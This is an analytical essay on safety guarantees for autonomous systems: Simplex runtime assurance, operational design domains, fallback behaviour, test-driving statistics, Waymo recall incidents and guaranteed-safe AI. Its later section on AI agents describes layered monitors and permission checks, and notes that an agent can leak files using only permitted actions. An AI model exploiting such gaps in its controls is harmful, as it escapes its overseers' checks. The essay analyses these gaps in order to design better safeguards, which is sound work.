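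In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, normally drives the vehicle. A simple backup controller is proven to keep the vehicle safe if it takes over in any state within a certain region, and a decision module hands control to the backup before the vehicle can leave that region. If the module checks ten times a second and the advanced controller might accelerate at 1 m/s² until the next check, the shuttle could be a metre closer to the barrier and slightly faster by then, so the module has to switch when the barrier is 26.5 m away rather than 25 m.

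It can be difficult to prove that a backup controller is safe from a whole region of states. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this proof by checking individual plans during operation. A plan is a list of commands. It is permanently safe if, under every disturbance the model allows, the vehicle stays safe while it follows the list and then repeats the last command forever. For the shuttle, "brake until stationary, then keep the brakes on" might be such a plan.

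The decision module always stores one permanently safe plan. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that starts with that command.
3. The decision module checks the new plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the stored plan stays.
4. The vehicle carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module removes that command from the list. If only one command is left, it stays in the list.

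The proof of safety is by induction. At the start, the stored plan is permanently safe. After the vehicle carries out the first command of such a plan, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. The module replaces a plan only with another that has passed the check, so the stored plan is permanently safe at every later step. Neither controller has to be correct, because the module never adopts a proposed plan that fails the check.

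This proof also holds for a module that rejects every proposal, which would leave the shuttle parked at the depot. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove separately that the advanced controller stays in charge under two conditions: its commands always leave a way to recover, and the other two components find and accept a safe plan whenever one exists. In one of their simulations, neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two collided without the decision module, but with it all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

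The check in step 3 relies on a model of the vehicle. If that model assumes dry roads, the module will accept plans that leave too little room to stop on packed snow. Simplex protects against a bad controller inside D, but it protects the vehicle outside D only if the backup's model is still valid there.

### A smaller promise outside the first domain

In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example, the car falls back on a backup system that provides weaker guarantees under weaker assumptions about the environment. They propose writing the specification as a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority. Inside the first domain, the car has to satisfy all the rules, which could include traffic law and comfort as well as avoiding collisions. The backup maintains only a core of them. There can be several levels of backup, and the monitors should predict when the current level's assumptions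 will fail, so that the car switches before they do.

For the shuttle, D might require a friction of at least 0.7, while a larger domain D₂ requires only 0.2, which packed snow still provides. In D₂ the shuttle promises only to stop without hitting anything. If the backup takes over in time, the probability of harm is then at most

f ≤ r + s·q₂,

where r limits the harm while the backup operates inside D₂, s limits the probability that the shuttle leaves D₂ as well, and q₂ limits the harm if it does. With r = 0.05%, s = 0.5% and nothing known about q₂, f is at most 0.55%. If a third level reduces q₂ to 10%, f falls to 0.1%, the value in the table at the start of this section. Like q, both r and s have to be limits given that the shuttle has just left D. However many levels there are, the last one also has an outside, where the only certain limit is 100%.

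The larger domain also limits the shuttle's speed on dry roads. If the shuttle can see only 30 m of clear road and might reach packed snow at any moment, it must drive no faster than 39 km/h to stop in time, and slower still once its reaction time is included. This limit works even if the monitor misses the snow, as long as the shuttle still sees the obstacle and brakes, though it seems overcautious on a dry road.

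### Adapting the controller outside the ODD

A system could revise its behaviour as conditions change, rather than have all the levels fixed in advance. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) propose such a method, SAVE, in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* and try it on a simplified autonomous ship.

SAVE divides the ODD into situations. In its example, a situation combines the density of two types of vessel (none, low or high for each) with the time to a possible collision (short or long), giving 18 situations. Tests before deployment provide the probability of moving from each situation to every other one or to a failure. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next situation depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance of failure from any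 starting situation.

At sea, the ship updates these probabilities from what it observes. If the calculated risk from its current situation exceeds a limit, SAVE does the following:

1. It calculates by how much each situation exceeds the limit.
2. It marks the worst one as a place where the ship must not continue. In the model, the ship then stays in that situation forever and no failure follows.
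3. It recalculates all the risks and repeats the process until no situation exceeds the limit, or until it has blocked a maximum number of situations, which was four in the experiments.

Vázquez and colleagues created 20 variants by randomly disturbing the probabilities to represent conditions outside the ODD, such as faster vessels. A fixed controller violated at least one requirement in every variant. SAVE found a controller that met every requirement in 14 of them. In the other six, it couldn't keep the risk of a near collision below the limit.

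The limits were very loose. Over the next 50 situations, the probability of having too little time to avoid a collision had to be below 99%, and the probability of a near collision below 95%. A ship with a 5.8% chance of a near collision in every situation would just meet the second requirement. The experiment therefore shows that the calculation can work, but not that the adapted ship is safe by any ordinary standard.

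For the ship, blocking a situation in step 2 means making a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision. The model implicitly assumes that the ship is safe from then on, so the calculated risk excludes the stop itself and anything that happens afterwards. Vázquez and colleagues leave the implementation of the crash stop to future work. The method also requires new conditions to fit its existing situations. It can learn that vessels have become faster, but it can't represent a drifting container because its grid counts only two types of vessel.

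### When stopping is unsafe

Most fallbacks for road vehicles end in a stop, which the legal rules for automated cars generally require. Some systems can't stop safely wherever they are. Mehmood and colleagues note that a drone might fly to the nearest emergency landing site, while fast fixed-wing aircraft could circle on paths that don't cross until a human intervenes. Circling meets their definition of permanent safety only if the model leaves out fuel. A real aircraft can circle only while its fuel lasts, so the guarantee needs a deadline by which someone has to take over.

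Stopping can be unsafe in some places. A shuttle that detects a sensor fault on a level crossing should clear the tracks before it stops, even though it has left D. The best fallback therefore depends on the location, so f should be a limit for each location rather than an average over the route.

Suppose it begins to snow while the shuttle is on a busy road, 400 m from a lay-by. If it stops in its lane, it will wait 20 minutes for help, with a one in 2,000 chance each minute that another vehicle hits it and injures someone, or about 1% in total. Driving to the lay-by at 15 km/h takes just over a minute and a half. If the risk of an injury on the way is one in 1,000, driving on is ten times safer than stopping. But the developer can know the risk of driving on only by testing the shuttle at low speed in snow, which is outside D, before the shuttle has to make such a drive.

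## How far can tests and road records establish the two numbers?

The shuttle's limits on harm inside D (ε), exits (λ) and harm given exit (q) have been assumptions so far. A developer can try to support them by driving and recording what happens, but the three limits need very different amounts of driving.

### The rule of three

Suppose the shuttles drive n hours inside D and hurt nobody. If the true rate of harm were r per hour, the chance of this record would be (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about 5% when r = 3/n and lower when r is higher. So either the rate is below 3/n, or the record had at most about a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which gives 3/n as an upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, after n trials without an event.

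| Figure | Claimed limit | Trials needed with no event | Trials needed with one event | Time for 1,000 shuttles with no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 in 10 million per hour | 30 million hours | 47 million hours | 8 years |
| λ | 1 in 10,000 per hour | 30,000 hours | 47,000 hours | 3 days |
| q | 1 in 100 per exit | 300 exits, or about 3 million hours | 470 exits, or about 4.7 million hours | 300 days |

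The last column is based on ten hours of driving a day. The time for q depends on λ, because a fleet that leaves D once every 10,000 hours must drive about 3 million hours to leave it 300 times.

The three-day figure for λ relies on a rule that assumes the trials are independent and that later service will resemble them. A thousand shuttles can easily collect 30,000 exit-free hours in three dry days in July, but those hours all come from the same three days of weather and give the developer no evidence about the exit rate in January.

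The rule also assumes that the system stays the same and that somebody notices every event. People usually notice injuries but may miss exits. In the last section's example, the monitor missed 1% of exits, but those caused about half of the harm from exits. A log of only the detected exits would make q look half as large as it is.

Each limit also has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the three is too low can be as high as 15%. A developer who wants 95% confidence in all three at once has to replace the 3 in the rule with about 4.1, which requires 41 million hours for ε.

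The shuttle's total risk of 1.1 in a million per hour includes the harm from exits, and 2.7 million harm-free hours of normal service would support that total directly. This is less than a tenth of the hours that ε alone requires. But the total applies only to the places where the fleet drove those hours. If the operator moves to a snowier city, the developer has no way to adjust a single total, but with separate figures can raise λ using local weather records and may be able to keep ε and q.

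The developer can also measure q faster by causing exits deliberately, for example by icing a test track. Three hundred staged exits might take a few weeks. They support a value of q for real exits only if they are at least as hard as the real ones, and a developer who stages easy exits will get a value that is too favorable.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety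 before they went on sale.

### Starting from what the developer already believes

Developers have some evidence about the rate before the test begins, for instance from proofs, simulations or earlier vehicles. In Bayesian statistics, they would express this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the rate, and update it as the hours accumulate. But nobody can justify the whole distribution, and with so few events the result depends heavily on its shape.

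Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and others developed for safety-critical software, requires much less from the assessor. The assessor states one belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the exit rate is at most one in 100,000 per hour". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable answer.

Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most a, and let r be the higher limit that the developer wants to claim. In the worst case, the rate is exactly a with probability θ and only just above r otherwise. After t hours without an event, the confidence that the rate is at most r is then at least

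θe^(−at) / (θe^(−at) + (1 − θ)e^(−rt)).

For the shuttle's exit rate, r is one in 10,000. With θ = 90% and a = one in 100,000, the confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 exit-free hours, instead of the 30,000 under the rule of three. With θ = 50%, it takes about 32,700 hours, slightly more than under the rule of three. If the assessor is 90% sure only that λ is at most r, the confidence never rises above 90%, however long the shuttles drive, because in the worst case the rate is either exactly r or very slightly above it, and driving can't distinguish the two.

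So prior evidence helps if it supports a rate well below the one the developer wants to claim. For ε, with a and r both a thousand times lower, the same 90% confidence reduces the hours required from 30 million to 8.3 million, which is still a lot. For λ, the hours are manageable, but it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence, since weather and maintenance records don't cover causes that nobody has thought of.

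### Many rare causes

Developers usually drive their vehicles, wait for surprises and fix the causes. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that this works well if a few causes produce most of the surprises, but badly if the surprises come from a great many causes that each occur very rarely, a pattern called a heavy tail.

Two hypothetical shuttle fleets each leave D once in 10,000 hours. The first has ten possible causes of exit, each occurring once in 100,000 hours, and the second has 10,000, each occurring once in 100 million hours. After a million hours, each fleet has made about 100 exits, and its developer fixes every cause seen so far. The first developer has probably seen all ten causes, so λ falls almost to zero. The second has seen about 100 of the 10,000, so λ falls by 1%. Halving the second fleet's λ this way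 would take 69 million hours.

The heavy tail undermines the prediction that the next version will be better, but it doesn't affect the estimate of λ, since both logs correctly show one exit per 10,000 hours. It also makes q harder to establish, because the inequality for total harm requires a limit that holds in every exit situation. Observing 300 harmless exits from each cause would take 30 million hours with ten causes and 30 billion with 10,000. The second developer will have to settle for an average over the exits that occurred.

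A developer can at least use the Good–Turing estimate to find out which kind of fleet this is. Under this estimate, the chance that the next exit has a cause never seen before is roughly the share of recorded exits whose cause appears only once in the log. That share is close to zero in the first fleet and about 99% in the second.

All this assumes a fixed set of causes, but a growing service keeps adding new ones. Until 21 November 2025, for example, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was permitted to operate in northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. By August 2026 it was deploying cars in 15 US cities, where they kept encountering situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

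New software raises the same problem. If the shuttle's developer releases a new version every month, 1,000 shuttles collect 300,000 hours with each one. That is ten times the hours needed for λ, a tenth of those needed for q and 1% of those needed for ε. To use the older hours too, the developer has to argue that the update made nothing worse, and that argument may be sound but relies on more than counting hours.

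### A safe region estimated from driving data

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric*, object that simple counting ignores driving conditions. Suppose a car drives one mile through evening traffic from the Empire State Building to Times Square and nobody dies. With 90% confidence, its death rate is at most 90 million per 100 million miles. This bound is absurdly high, but their objection is that it would be the same if the car had driven the route at 3 a.m. on empty streets.

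They therefore jointly estimate the region of situations in which the car is safe and how safe it is there. A few measured quantities describe each situation. For a car that follows another, these are the two cars' speeds and the distance between the cars. If the description includes the nearest vehicle in each of six areas around the car, there are 13 quantities, and with pedestrians there are 17. The description usually leaves out road curvature, friction and weather, which count as disturbances.

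Weng and colleagues use pairs of successive situations from recorded driving. They draw an outline called an α-shape around the recorded points and look for a region that contains no collisions and is almost invariant, meaning that the car stays inside the region when it starts from all but a small share of the situations in it. They can put an upper limit on that share with a stated confidence, without assuming anything about how other drivers behave.

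This method comes closer to bounding the exit rate than Christensen and colleagues' method of deriving an ODD from recorded conditions, which identifies familiar conditions but doesn't use what the car did next. Even if the car leaves the region from only a small share of situations, it can still leave often. Suppose that share is one in 1,000 and the car records ten situations a second. If these were random draws from the region, the car would leave it 36 times an hour. To keep exits to one per 10,000 hours, the share would have to be one in 360 million. By the rule of three, establishing that would take just over a billion recorded pairs, or 30,000 hours of driving, the same as before.

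The method doesn't reduce the driving required, but it gives the developer a map of the region as well as a rate. The data also have to follow the same distribution as the traffic where the car will operate, so the developer has to collect new data for a new city.

### What crash rates measure

Waymo's crash record is good. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo has since claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human-driven vehicles, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

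These rates are evidence about total harm in the service as it ran. They combine crashes inside the domain with crashes that followed an exit, so they can't show how much each contributed. Since most of the driving is routine, they mainly reflect ordinary operation. They are also weak evidence about new parts of the domain. For example, Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles only in November 2025, after Kusano and colleagues had published their results.

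Waymo now serves more than half a million trips a week, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). If the average trip lasts 15 minutes, the fleet drives about 125,000 hours with passengers every week. At that rate, it would take about six months to reach the 3 million hours that the shuttle needs for q, and under five years to reach the 30 million for ε. A large operator can therefore establish rates that Kalra and Paddock thought test fleets could not, as long as its cars and cities stay the same throughout that time.

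### Exit or failure inside the domain?

The incidents that led to Waymo's recalls are more informative about the two numbers than its crash rates are. Because Waymo owns the cars, these recalls usually mean a software update or a restriction on where the cars drive. Each incident could be classified as a failure inside the domain or an exit from it, and the classification determines which number it affects.

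Some cases clearly belong in ε. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). School buses are part of ordinary weekday traffic, so any injury from this fault counts toward ε. So does the injury risk from a collision in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Federal officials are investigating that collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

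In November 2026, NHTSA reopened the school-bus case to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. A developer who restarted the count at zero on the day of the update and assumed a lower rate afterward would have been wrong.

Flooded roads are harder to classify. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed and drove on. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it narrowed the "approved scope of operation" of its 3,791 driverless vehicles the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

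Before that day, the approved scope evidently allowed the car on that road in that weather, so the failure occurred inside the declared domain. But D covers only what the evidence supports, and if Waymo had no evidence that its cars could handle deep water, the flooded lane was outside D. In that case, the car left D, its monitor detected this, and the fallback was inadequate because the car slowed when it should have stopped.

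The two readings also differ in which number each remedy changes. If the flood counts as an exit from the domain, keeping cars away from roads that may flood reduces λ but leaves q unchanged, while software that reliably stops the car would reduce q. If the flood counts as inside the domain, both measures reduce ε, and a reader of the new figure couldn't tell whether the cars had become better at handling floods or were just avoiding them.

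### The closed freeway lanes

Roadworks were Waymo's most persistent problem in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on six occasions in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It updated their software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

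Waymo had more closed-lane events in the autumn, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to the recall documents cited in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo then paused freeway trips elsewhere and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It was still working on a remedy in late November.

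Waymo said that in the May events the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a bad decision in a situation the car may have understood. The second looks more like a case where the car left its operating domain and the monitor failed to detect it. The DMV, however, treats a closed lane as inside the domain. MyNewsLA reports that before freeway trips can resume, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations "within their operational design domain".

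Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven events behind the November recall, when cars drove among construction workers in closed lanes. If these events were failures inside the domain, they don't affect ε, because ε limits injuries and none were reported. They don't affect λ either, because the cars never left the domain.

If the events were exits, they count toward the estimates of both λ and q. Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet drove 100,000 hours on freeways in those six weeks. Eleven exits in that time give a 95% upper limit on λ of about 1.8 in 10,000 per hour. Eleven harmless exits give an upper limit on q of 24%, far above one in 100. Multiplying the two limits gives an upper figure of about 43 injuries per million freeway hours.

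Applying the rule of three directly to 100,000 hours without an injury gives an upper limit of 30 injuries per million hours. The two-step estimate gives a higher limit because it multiplies two cautious figures. Unlike the direct figure, though, it shows that the record contains very little evidence about what happens after a car enters a closed lane.

If one of the cars had hit a worker, the incentives would be reversed. A company could keep the injury out of ε by counting the event as an exit from the domain. The injury would then appear only in q, which few companies publish. It is safest to decide how to classify such events before the driving starts. If closed lanes are inside the domain, the safety specification should also count driving into one as a violation, whether or not anyone is hurt.

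The other November recall involved a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car was following an officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Officers direct traffic in every city, so this was most likely a failure inside D. But if D requires a clear view of whoever is directing traffic, the car left D when it lost sight of the officer, and the collision is evidence about q.

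The closed-lane problem returned after the June update, which fits Koopman's argument, since closures vary widely and a fix for one layout may not work for the next. The problem could also have a single cause that the update failed to remove. The published counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They aren't enough to calculate a rate either, because the July recall report gives the number of vehicles but not their hours on freeways.

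California's new rules could provide rough public evidence of how often fallbacks occur. Companies will have to report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The reports of immobilised vehicles are relevant because these vehicles have often just stopped at the end of a fallback.

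The state's older data are less suitable. Companies report each disengagement, in which a safety driver takes over because of a technology failure or another concern. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to 30 November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles*, but the DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparisons. Disengagements overcount exits when a careful driver takes over before the car has left its domain, and undercount them when nobody notices that it has left. The takeover also prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done next, which is what q measures.

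### Many cars at once

The roadworks events came in clusters: five in Phoenix on 19 April, seven cars in the Bay Area on 18 May, and three cars on Route 101 on 5 November. Cars with the same software that reach the same cones are likely to make the same mistake, so seven cars at one closure are closer to one trial than to seven. If the eleven autumn events involved only six separate closures, the upper limit on q rises from 24% to 39%.

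A shared cause can also overload the fallback. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo explained in a blog post that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

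Going by the design, a dark signal is inside the domain, and the 7,000 successful crossings support that. But the design also relied on remote staff answering promptly. If D includes that condition, the cars that were kept waiting had left D, and the power cut both caused them to leave and slowed the help they needed. A developer could test one car at one dark signal 300 times, get a quick answer from the remote staff every time, and never learn about the queue.

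## Can such guarantees cover AI systems in an open world?

The shuttle has one job, and engineers already know how to measure most of the conditions it depends on, such as speed, friction and visibility. A general-purpose AI system may write software and negotiate contracts, working among people who react to what it does. Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter in such a setting, which is roughly what researchers mean by an open world.

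### Making the domain part of the proof

Most guarantees have the form "if the system stays in D, it probably causes no harm". For proofs based on the laws of physics, Dalrymple and colleagues use a specification that also requires the system to stay where the theory is accurate, so the guarantee in effect covers both staying in D and causing no harm.

Suppose a verifier proves, relative to the world model, that

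P(no harm by T and no exit by T) ≥ 1 − p.

As with a barrier certificate, the model only has to be right about steps that start in D. If it is, the inequality holds in the real world too, so the probability of harm by T is at most p. The developer doesn't need a value for q, because the specification counts every exit as a failure. This makes the specification hard to meet. If the shuttle leaves D once every 10,000 hours, no proof can bring p below about one in a thousand for a ten-hour shift, even if every exit is harmless.

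The proof doesn't establish that the theory is accurate inside D. This is a small worry for fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues note that quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. A shuttle obeys the same physics in a snowstorm as in sunshine, so if the theory is fundamental physics, D is enormous and the shuttle would never leave it. But nobody can simulate a street atom by atom. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining simpler models, much as physicists treat a fluid as continuous although it consists of molecules. Each model has a narrower domain of its own, and the specification has to keep the system inside all of them at once.

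We also can't learn from physics whether the road is icy this morning. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physics alone. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) therefore asks for a guarantee that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones. The proof covers icy roads only if the family includes them. Choosing the family amounts to defining D again, and no proof can show that the actual world belongs to it.

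Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme that Dalrymple's thesis launched, answers sceptics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that a model needs to be sound, not exact. For example, the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true without giving the exact temperature. A model made of such claims over-approximates the world, meaning it allows everything that can happen and perhaps more. One critical comment on the post calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and another asks how anyone would build one of human psychology.

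A worst-case model of pedestrians is easy to build, but a shuttle that relies on it must drive very slowly. Suppose the model allows anyone standing a metre from the shuttle's path to step out at 2 metres per second at any moment. The person would reach the path in half a second, so to stop in time on a dry road, the shuttle must pass at no more than about 12 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. If the model also allows for children who run at 4 metres per second, the limit falls to about 6 km/h, and few people would ride in a shuttle that slow, even though the guarantee is sound.

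### A dispute about driving

A designer can avoid this drawback by assuming that people behave reasonably. David Manheim does so in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a 2024 forum post that defends provable safety for narrow tasks. The car he describes has an operating-system kernel provably free of certain bugs, and sensors with known failure rates. A neural network may do the driving, but simple verified code blocks any command that breaks the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of driving that covers matters such as safe distances and right of way. A car that follows these rules provably won't cause an accident, as long as its sensors are right and other road users behave as the model assumes.

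Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied that this approach works for known hazards. But a car must also recognise new things, so they have to look different from familiar ones in its internal representation, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that they will. Companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport, and toddlers and kangaroos are hard to predict. Dietterich concluded that safety in an open world can't be proved, because it "relies on perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification, which is impossible".

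Requiring perfection is too strict, because an upper limit on the chance of an unrecognised hazard would be enough, even if it were a gross overestimate. For example, a shuttle that never leaves the depot won't hit a kangaroo, even if it can't recognise one. But once the shuttle is in service, the limit has to cover hazards that nobody has thought of. Unless the operator closes the world, for instance by fencing off the route, such a limit can come only from experience, which is a reliable guide only if future conditions resemble past ones. This supports a weaker version of Dietterich's conclusion, that in an open world a developer can estimate the risk from unrecognised hazards but can't prove a limit on it.

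Manheim accepted the general point but denied that it affects the narrow goal of a car that doesn't cause accidents. Manheim compared this goal to secure code, which is worth having even though it can't stop a fraudster from deceiving an employee. Dietterich suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", and Manheim changed the post's title accordingly. Dietterich also suggested measuring progress by how far researchers shrink the assumptions. This is a good measure if shrinking an assumption means making it less likely to fail. Researchers could also shorten the list by merging ten assumptions into "conditions are normal", but that wouldn't improve safety.

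Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, criticized the driving model itself. Manheim had originally written that cars following RSS would only have accidents if their sensors were wrong. Habryka pointed out that even when every sensor works, a road can be more slippery than the car estimates, or the software can misread the road's layout. Real pedestrians don't follow RSS either. In Habryka's view, the RSS proof applies to a toy world, and the whole question is whether it carries over to real roads.

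Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out illegally and for meteors. But Manheim replied that the RSS paper does cover pedestrians. In a residential street, for example, they have priority, and a car must always be able to respond in time to stay half a metre away from them. Manheim considered slippery roads a matter for traditional engineering analysis.

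Habryka was right about the original sentence. Otherwise, the two were largely arguing about different bounds. Within its domain, RSS bounds the crashes that the car causes at zero. Misjudged ice and reckless pedestrians take the car outside the proof's domain, and leaving them to traditional engineering means someone else has to supply λ and q. Suppose somebody near the car breaks the model's assumptions once in 1,000 hours, and one such breach in 100 leads to an injury. That is 10 injuries per million hours, about nine times the shuttle's limit for all causes, yet under RSS the car might count as the cause of none of them.

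The word "cause" is also a problem. Another participant asked who is to blame if a car slides on ice that the city could have cleared. A court may need to decide that, but a regulator who wants fewer injuries should count every injury, regardless of who is to blame.

### If every strategy rests on assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world, and this reply also applies to objections like Habryka's. They add the stronger claim that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it at all.

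The first claim is true, but it doesn't show that a proof's assumptions are any safer than the alternatives. A fleet's accident record can support a limit on injuries without any model of pedestrians. That inference relies on one large assumption, that future service will resemble the past, while a proof might rely on 200 smaller ones. If each of the 200 has a 99.9% probability of holding, independently of the others, the probability that they all hold is only 82%. But engineers can check them one at a time, before anyone has been hurt. This matters most for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because there could be no earlier record of it.

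Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But such a system needs a model that is right about only one plan, while a verifier needs one that people can audit and that is right about every plan the system might choose.

### Naming the conditions

An ODD for a car lists conditions that a sensor can measure. The conditions that make a chatbot's advice harmful are much harder to write down. Advice to take aspirin is fine for most adults but can be dangerous for someone on blood thinners, and the user may not tell the chatbot which drugs they take.

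In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed ODDs for general-purpose models, arguing that these models have so many uses that their risks are otherwise intractable to evaluate. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. The proposed taxonomy covers the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises, protected characteristics such as race, and assets such as data. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on skin colours poorly represented in its training data.

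Assessors are supposed to consider how all these categories interact. The 17 application areas and 19 protected characteristics already make 323 pairs, without the other three categories. Khlaaf also leaves the likelihood of each hazard out of scope, partly because software fails through design flaws rather than at random, as a worn part does. The taxonomy therefore helps to describe D but doesn't provide ε or λ. A design flaw can still have a failure rate, though. The classifier fails about as often as patients with the affected skin colours come in, so its risk depends on which clinic uses it.

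More recent work concerns AI agents, which use a language model to plan and then act through software tools or a robot. In *Position*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) define an agent's ODD as a certified set of world states. The ODD covers physical conditions, sensor state, context such as the time of day, authorisation rules, and social norms such as privacy. Inside the ODD, an "autonomy envelope" sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use, and how long it may continue before the next checkpoint.

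Their design has three layers: the first checks the plan against instructions and policies, the second checks the situation against the ODD, and the third checks the agent's actions as it carries them out. If each layer works with probability 99%, all three work with probability at least 3 × 0.99 − 2 = 97%, even if their failures are related. The second layer must also keep the system inside the ODD, so its 1% chance of failure has to include the chance of an exit.

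Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to estimate these probabilities well. Each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps, the same instruction can produce different plans, and a new language model requires new estimates. They would like guarantees that weaken gradually as a situation moves away from the certified ones, but this requires a measure of distance. Distance is harder to measure for instructions than for speeds, because "delete the backups" and "don't delete the backups" are close as text but have opposite meanings. Christensen and colleagues' method, which judges a condition by its distance from recorded ones, would have the same problem with language.

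*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an operational envelope for agents in companies, which includes permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties and regulatory rules. Permissions are the easiest part to enforce, because software can refuse any action that isn't on the list. But an agent allowed to read customer files and send emails can leak the files using only permitted actions. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) advises developers not to rely only on checks of individual actions. It also concludes that agents that plan as they go can't be verified before execution, and recommends monitoring them at runtime.

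Some critics doubt that a general system can be made safe this way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that people use such systems for many unanticipated tasks, which makes it hard to assure safety across all of them. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Dobbe argues that claims about software safety mean nothing without a context of use, and that very flexible software tends to become too complex for anyone to understand. Dobbe would build simpler systems for many safety-critical uses.

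This supports Khlaaf's demand for a separate assessment of each use, but it counts against certifying a general system for a limited domain. The strength of that objection depends on whether the system can recognise when it is leaving the domain. Suppose a company certifies an assistant only for processing invoices, and one request in 20 is about something else. The assistant can refuse those requests with little harm, whereas a car that stops on a motorway is in danger. But a request for tax advice is harder to recognise when it looks like a question about an invoice.

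### When use changes the world

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so they conclude that developers should assume conditions will shift. In their example, people drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them, so a million safe miles may be weak evidence that the next million will be safe.

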